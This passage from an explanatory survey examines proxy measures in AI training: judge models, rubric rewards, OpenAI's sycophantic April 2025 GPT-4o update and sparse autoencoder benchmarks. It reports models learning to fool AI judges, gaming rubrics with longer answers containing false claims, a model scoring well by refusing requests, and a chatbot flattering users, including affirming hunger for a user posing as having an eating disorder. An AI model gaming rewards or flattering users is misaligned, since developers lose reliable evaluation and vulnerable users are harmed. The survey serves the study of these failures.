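pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The bound holds because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. It shows how large a false gain could be, but does not predict that a judge will be wrong. The table uses the accuracy before training, since self-play barely changed it.

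| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, little reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, little reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, written reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, questions about common misconceptions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

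The judge can miss many errors even when the gap is small. With written reasoning, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

Zhou next tried a panel of three judges from different model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which accepted an answer only if all three did. In the most favourable of three runs, the panel accepted 55% of the self-trained model's wrong answers, compared with 91% for the Qwen judge alone. But it also accepted only about 64% of the right answers, so its approval was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 31 percentage points before training to 9 afterwards.

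Using the panel as the reward raised the share of the model's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. The model had learned to give answers that satisfied all three panel judges, and these also convinced the Qwen judge.

Judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they had to solve the problem first. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. A judge that forms its answer independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so f cannot exceed the judge's error rate on those problems. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer also worked as a training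 reward, accepting none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problems and a program can compare the answers. On programming problems, the same rule helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a Gemma model, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

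### What a panel of judges adds

Even without any training against them, judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their panel applied two styles of prompt to each of five small open-weight models, giving ten judges. With an average correlation of 0.21, it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. For three stronger models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4.

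These three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. Even with an accurate panel, researchers can overstate their evidence if they treat matching votes as independent, because the models can make the same errors. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that one set of answers was significantly better when they counted every vote as independent, but not when they used a test that allowed for shared errors.

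Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. On three sets of 1,000 language-understanding questions, each with labels from 100 people, the panel was worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. Adding more judges of this kind would hardly help, because n_eff approaches 1/ρ as n grows, and 1/ρ was about 2.6 on the first set. The best single judge matched the panel on one set and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the others. Kohli picked that judge after seeing the scores, which slightly favours it but is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points.

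Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose judges from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Among the strong judges tested by Hossain and colleagues, pairs from different developers had almost the same error correlation (0.42) as pairs of Gemini models (0.40), while pairs of one strong and one small judge had a correlation of only 0.07. A weaker judge can therefore add more independent evidence than a second strong one, although adding the small judges did not make the majority vote more accurate than that of the best strong panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different class of grading model, so using another kind of judge does not guarantee independent errors either.

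Panels have still improved training in some cases. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Training on a plain average of several judges' scores did no better than training on the best single judge's scores. The researchers got better results by giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The model trained this way beat those trained with any single judge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by physicians' criteria, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. The GPQA Diamond result is the stronger evidence because it does not depend on an AI judge's opinion.

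### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that it never rewarded in training. Developers often train a student model on answers written by a stronger model, so the student's answers come to resemble the stronger model's in some ways. If the stronger model or a closely related one then acts as the judge, it may prefer the student's answers because of that resemblance. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this bias.

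GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 requests, and the researchers trained separate copies of the same small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from both students' teachers. If that average is 50%, a score of 20% means that the student won 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher.

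For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same families. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. A high score could mean either that one judge is too generous or that the other is too harsh.

Style explains part of the bias. In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style but keep their content, which roughly halved the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking them to identify those answers is not a useful safeguard.

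The bias also depended on how the student learned. When the large models only compared pairs of answers and the students learned from those preferences by DPO, the score was small, at 5.2%, even though the judge had also supplied the training signal. A fixed set of comparisons probably gives a student less opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses than the 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

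A more recent test found no sign of leakage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges of two student models trained on Claude-generated data for a dental hygiene coach. If Claude favoured its own students, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the students trained on more of that data. No measure showed this for both students. The test would have missed any favouritism that was already at full strength with the smallest training set, which had 1,000 examples.

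### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each request, instead of asking it for one overall score. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but both the judge and the rubric can be wrong.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At each check, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from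 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. These figures are conservative because a credit counted as wrong only if all three outside judges rejected it.

Using a stronger judge did not solve the second problem. When the outside judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of requests. When the same judges compared the same answers without rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

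The rubrics partly explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on checking facts or avoiding unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The verdict without rubrics is also only an AI's opinion, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not directly test whether changing the rubrics would fix the problem. Still, a developer who replaced the judge but kept the rubrics would have reported a result that looked excellent.

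### Confirmation by another developer's judge

Judges from other model families can catch errors that judges from the training judge's own family miss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared two evaluations of a medical model trained with rubrics. Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, the model gained 17.7 points for coverage and lost 8.2 on physicians' criteria. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from another family, it gained only 5.5 points for coverage and lost 28.1 on physicians' criteria.

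Some gains survive such a check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that training a model with expert-based rubrics also improved its answers according to two judges from other model families that did not see the rubric. The paper treats the score on the training rubric as uninformative because training is certain to raise it.

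The most detailed example is *ArGen* (2025), in which Madan trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as a medical assistant. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its answers for safety, helpfulness and keeping to medical topics, and fixed rules penalized off-topic answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet later graded the original and trained models on 100 difficult medical scenarios.

| Measure | Change according to Gemini | Change according to Claude |
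|---|---|---|
| Combined score | +34.5% | +25.0% |
| Keeping to medical topics | +79.1% | +70.9% |
| Safety | +19.5% | +5.2% |
| Helpfulness | +7.8% | −7.4% |

The two judges gave the original model almost the same combined score, 0.637 and 0.636, but after training Gemini gave it 0.857 and Claude gave it 0.795. Claude was therefore not simply stricter. The gain under Claude was about 72% of the gain under Gemini, and the remaining 28% may reflect answers that Gemini in particular rates highly. The judges agreed most closely on off-topic answers, which fell from about a third of the total to 4% under both.

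Claude was not a completely independent judge, because Madan had also used its scores to choose the best of 15 saved versions of the model. This probably made little difference, since a version Madan picked as typical still scored 23% above the original. Gemini had also generated the medical questions.

Claude's agreement makes it unlikely that the improvement is only a quirk of Gemini's grading, but it can't rule out a weakness that both judges share. This matters here because the Llama model in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues also got high scores by refusing requests, and a medical assistant that refused everything would never go off topic. The modest fall in helpfulness is evidence against such blanket refusal, as is an example Madan published in which a user asks about a persistent cough and a phone plan, and the model gives medical advice and politely declines the phone plan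 question. The model therefore probably did get better at keeping to medical topics, but the claimed gain in helpfulness is not established. Having clinicians read a sample of the answers would have been a better test than adding a third AI judge.

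## User approval in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o

Human verdicts, like an AI judge's, can mislead if a developer both trains on them and cites them as evidence. This happened, at least in part, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear even when this was dishonest or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

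### The new reward signal

OpenAI usually builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. The reward in reinforcement learning is a weighted mix of signals such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

The April update changed the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of the data, among other things. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. User approval had probably influenced earlier versions too, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the incident, mentions thumbs feedback as a normal part of training.

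OpenAI has not explained how it turned clicks into a reward. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks. This would be unusual but possible. Each click rates a single answer, so the reward model would have to estimate the chance of a thumbs-up instead of learning from comparisons between pairs of answers. Lambert also suspects that the two buttons differ in value. People mostly click thumbs-down in frustration, but it is less clear who regularly clicks thumbs-up, or why.

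### Review and launch

OpenAI reviewed updates in four ways:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of requests that tested mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the model and judged its behaviour. They compared it with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.
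- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (made-up facts), mainly to track progress.
- A small A/B test gave some users the new model and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns.

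*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the April update, and that the company ran A/B tests with users on the handful that had the highest intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

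The offline results for the update also looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these doubts but launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the worst effects, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

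### Where the reward and the evidence overlapped

Only one of the reported measures was the same kind of data as the new reward signal.

| Measure | Relation to the new reward | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in the A/B test | Same kind of click | No separate figure published |
| Side-by-side choices in the A/B test | Different question, also answered by users | Users preferred HH |
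| Usage patterns in the A/B test | Different measure of the same users | Users more likely to return daily |
| Offline evaluations | Separate | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Separate | Some testers had doubts |

The clicks in the A/B test were new responses to the new model, so they were a kind of held-out data and could have shown that the reward predicted clicks badly. But the test could not show whether clicks were a bad guide to what is good for users, because a user who rewards flattery in one conversation will probably reward it in the next. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave the clicks when it decided to launch.

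The other A/B measures avoided this exact overlap but shared much of its bias. John Schulman, who worked on the gold-model experiment, suggests in a remark quoted by Lambert that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the answer. In an A/B test, users do both. Someone who asks if a business idea is good may prefer the answer that praises it, whether the test records a click or a choice between two answers.

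Daily return is also ambiguous, since people may come back to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes frequent use a poor sign of benefit, though it does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

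User approval also helped select HH from the finalists, so by the launch decision it had served as a training reward, a way to choose between versions and a reason to release the winner. A fresh A/B test of HH alone would have removed any effect of luck in the selection, but not a bias that every user shared.

The offline evaluations shared no data with the training, but they did not catch the sycophancy because none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made this work part of the launch review. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

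A/B tests also measure averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, so the average would hardly change even if the new model harmed all of them.

Real users preferred the new model in A/B tests, so the proxy probably failed mainly because what they liked in the moment differed from what was good for them. A reward model that predicted their preferences poorly, as in the gold-model experiments, is less likely to have been the main problem.

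The update may not have been worse for every user. Lambert raises the possibility that it was a better assistant for most requests but failed at personal reflection and debate. The public complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the company has not published the share of HH's answers that were sycophantic.

### How much the testers' doubts were worth

The expert testers' impressions were the most independent evidence OpenAI had. The company had not trained the model to satisfy these testers, and their doubts did not depend on whether users enjoyed an answer. However, they were not complete outsiders, because the team that ran the spot checks was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and had spent years shaping its personality.

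Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. One team member told the reporters that HH had felt off. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding. If the Times account is right, OpenAI had a more precise warning than its post suggests.

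The testers were right about this update, but one case can't show how reliable such warnings are. That also depends on how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem and that testers object to 80% of those. An objection then raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to about 18% if testers also object to 40% of the good updates, or to 64% if they object to only 5% of them. Lambert notes that models which seem strange are common and that identifying what is wrong with them can be very hard, so false alarms may be frequent.

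Still, an 18% chance would probably justify a short delay for a product with 500 million weekly users. Even without proof that the update was bad, the testers' doubts gave OpenAI a good reason to find out what was bothering them, for example by counting flattering answers in a random sample of conversations.

### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have increased sycophancy when combined. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said the user feedback likely amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

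Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If both are added, with 20% each, the flattering answer wins by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published the actual weights of its reward signals, and some of its changes were not reward signals.

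Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had similarly written in its first explanation that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Lambert sees the episode partly as ordinary overoptimisation of an easily exploited reward.

None of these accounts includes an ablation, an experiment that repeats the training with one change left out. Retraining the update without the thumbs signal and comparing sycophancy in the two versions would have shown how much that signal contributed. Without such a test, the evidence suggests that user feedback was a likely contributor but does not establish that it was the sole cause.

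The previous version's behaviour also makes a single cause less likely. OpenAI restored a model from late March, known internally as GG, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. The rollback therefore removed only the latest increase in sycophancy. If the separate thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot have caused GG's sycophancy.

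### Changes to the launch review

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the review, give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

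OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of requests, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. The training objective and the evaluation metric overlap here as they did in the GPT-4o update, though the sycophancy score is a better proxy than user approval. OpenAI did not state whether the same grader supplied both the rewards and the reported scores, so part of the improvement could reflect sycophancy that the grader fails to detect.

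OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests of the fast model. It was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Sycophancy fell by a similar 64% on the fixed requests, so the improvement was not limited to the test set. OpenAI made better use of A/B testing than in April, because it checked what the model wrote instead of only whether users were pleased. These results still do not rule out a flaw in the grader.

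A Stanford laboratory, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. It found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. The comparison was more independent than OpenAI's own tests, but it tested an ability related to sycophancy rather than sycophancy itself.

OpenAI was also more open about a later change in tone, when it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025. It announced the change and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

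OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) still presents that model's changes in tone as a direct response to user feedback, and acknowledges that problems with tone do not always show up in benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy score in its safety section, but it reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. The new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. A review during online experiments found no increase in undesirable answers, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the two kinds of test differed. OpenAI's launch review for the April 2025 update had included no comparable test.

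OpenAI's promise to block a launch over qualitative doubts is the most important one and the hardest to verify. OpenAI publishes system cards for the models it releases, so the cards do not show which models it held back. Commercial pressure to follow usage figures has also continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

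## Sparse autoencoders judged by reconstruction error

Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks arrive at their answers. Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses, so researchers can't check a method's findings against the right answer and rely on proxies instead. They train one of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a few components, because they can measure how accurate the reconstruction is. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have also mostly compared new SAE designs by this measure.

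### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many sparse autoencoder studies use, an activation has 2,304 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts.

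The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and that it packs in far more features than the space has dimensions. This can work if only a few features are active at once. An activation x is then a weighted sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

where the f's are the feature directions and the a's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero.

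An SAE tries to recover the f's from a large collection of activations:

1. The encoder computes z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). It multiplies the activation by a table of weights, adds an offset and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The sparse code z has one strength for each learned feature.
2. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of the few directions that are active.
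3. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term of this loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths in the code, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs have nested groups of features, meant to capture both general and specific concepts.

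Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

An explained variance of 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Researchers have inferred from high values that the SAE found the model's true features, reasoning that a few wrong directions could not add up to a good copy. Measuring explained variance on new text rules out overfitting, but it does not test this inference.

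The loss can favour wrong features even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a model has one feature for mammals and another, at right angles to it, for pigs, and both are active with strength 1 whenever the text mentions a pig. With the true features, the sparsity penalty for that text is 2λ. An SAE could instead learn a single direction halfway between the two, use it for pigs with strength √2, and keep the mammal feature for all other mammals. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty falls to 1.41λ, so training favours a mammal feature that doesn't activate on pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that inexplicably misses 5% of them.

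### Artificial data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the inference on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and set to use about 20 at a time. For each true feature, they found the learned feature with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

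In the simpler version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 true features. BatchTopK matched only 3 with a similarity above 0.8. TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the true features.

In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 0.71 of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, so explained variance did not reflect the difference in how many features each design found.

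The SAEs mainly found the most common features. This was enough for a decent score because, under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. Missing a feature that is active once in 100,000 examples adds almost nothing to the average error. This matters for safety research, which often looks for rare behaviour.

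Korznikov and colleagues made the features in their test independent and argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. But their test is probably harder than the real task in one respect, because its features interfere with each other more. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to the reading for any other feature, whose own signal is about 1. For 160 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the noise would be about 0.26.

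The team also tested explained variance on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with related features, where it did better. It ranked eight SAEs in the same order as the average similarity between true and learned features, except for one swapped neighbouring pair. The absolute values were still misleading, because an SAE with an explained variance of 0.80 had an average similarity of only 0.32. Explained variance may therefore help researchers choose between SAEs even when a high value does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

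### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues used null baselines, deliberately handicapped SAEs that show what score comes for free. They made three kinds:

- A frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder has random weights that determine what each feature responds to. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
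- A soft-frozen decoder has random directions that can move during training, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, and compared them on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe what a feature responds to and a second use the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. For sparse probing, they picked the one feature most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could detect the concept from that feature alone. Guessing scores 0.5 on both the interpretability and probing tests. For causal editing, they changed some of the feature activations to alter one fact,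 for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features.

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | no average given | 0.69 | 0.55 |
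| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | no average given | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as a near match on all four measures: 0.79 against 0.85, 0.87 against 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 and 0.73 against 0.72. But they take the best frozen version for each measure, and no single baseline did that well on all four. Both kinds of baseline with a fully frozen part explained far less variance than the trained SAE.

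The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that start, while a random direction in Gemma's space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The team also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, which lowers the maximum from 0.6 to 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69, but sparse probing fell only to 0.64 and causal editing only to 0.68. SAEs can therefore get most of their score on these two measures with directions that have moved very little from their random starts.

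Fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than frozen versions in all 30 of the team's comparisons, but significantly higher sparse probing scores in only 21 and significantly higher editing scores in only 20. The explained variance result was close to guaranteed, because all the SAEs were optimising reconstruction and the frozen ones had fewer ways to improve it. It is therefore weak evidence that explained variance is the best of these measures.

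Some of the near matches reflect the measure more than the SAEs. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 on sparse probing. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing score on that model is therefore very weak evidence about whether the trained SAE found real features.

TopK succeeded on artificial data but had no clear advantage over its frozen versions on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the success was an artefact of the simplified data. Their results don't establish this, because measures that barely distinguish trained from frozen SAEs can't show whether TopK found the real features. The team presents its work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

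### SAEBench and its audit

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they thought reconstruction at a given level of sparsity was necessary for a good SAE but not sufficient. It has eight measures, including the three that Korznikov and colleagues borrowed. Its own measure of reconstruction is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H is the model's average error in predicting the next token when it uses its original activations (H_orig), the SAE's reconstructions of them (H*), or zeros in their place (H₀). A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations.

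Chanin (2026), one of SAEBench's developers, later audited most of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He reran them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and compared some of them with ground truth on synthetic data.

| Measure | What it tests | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from reconstructions | Can separate similar SAEs |
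| Interpretability | Whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active | Little noise, but cannot separate similar SAEs |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features capture a known concept | Tracks true features; a version with 113 datasets is the most reliable measure |
| Causal editing | Whether changing the code alters one fact and leaves others alone | The combined score has little noise |
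| Feature absorption | Whether a feature misses cases that it should cover | Outside the audit |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes biology knowledge only | Outside the audit |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features removes a classifier's bias, such as linking professions with gender | Unreliable |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one class's features harms only that class's classifier | Unreliable |

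Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to evaluate more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures, at least with the usual 40 to 200 active features. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would therefore have rejected the Matryoshka design. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction but made feature absorption worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

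Chanin's audit weakens this result somewhat, because the two unreliable measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, were among the five that Matryoshka won. On artificial data, Chanin included a perfect SAE, built from the true features and their exact strengths. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 10 features, its scores correlated at 0.65 with the similarity between true and learned features, but when it deleted 500, the correlation was −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with that similarity when it deleted 10 features. With 500 deletions, scores on both measures fell as the SAEs trained. Matryoshka's remaining wins are in absorption, causal editing and sparse probing.

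The audit also affects how to interpret the frozen baselines. Chanin estimates that two single scores on the original sparse probing test must differ by at least 0.035 before the gap is reliable, and the gap between the best frozen SAE and the trained one was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs, but a modest benefit from training would still be hard to detect with this test.

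Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times, and found that on many measures the best variant depended on the training seed. None separated SAEs as cleanly as reconstruction error did. This gives researchers a practical reason to keep optimising reconstruction error, even though a precise score can measure the wrong thing.

### Reproducibility across random seeds

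If SAEs find the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

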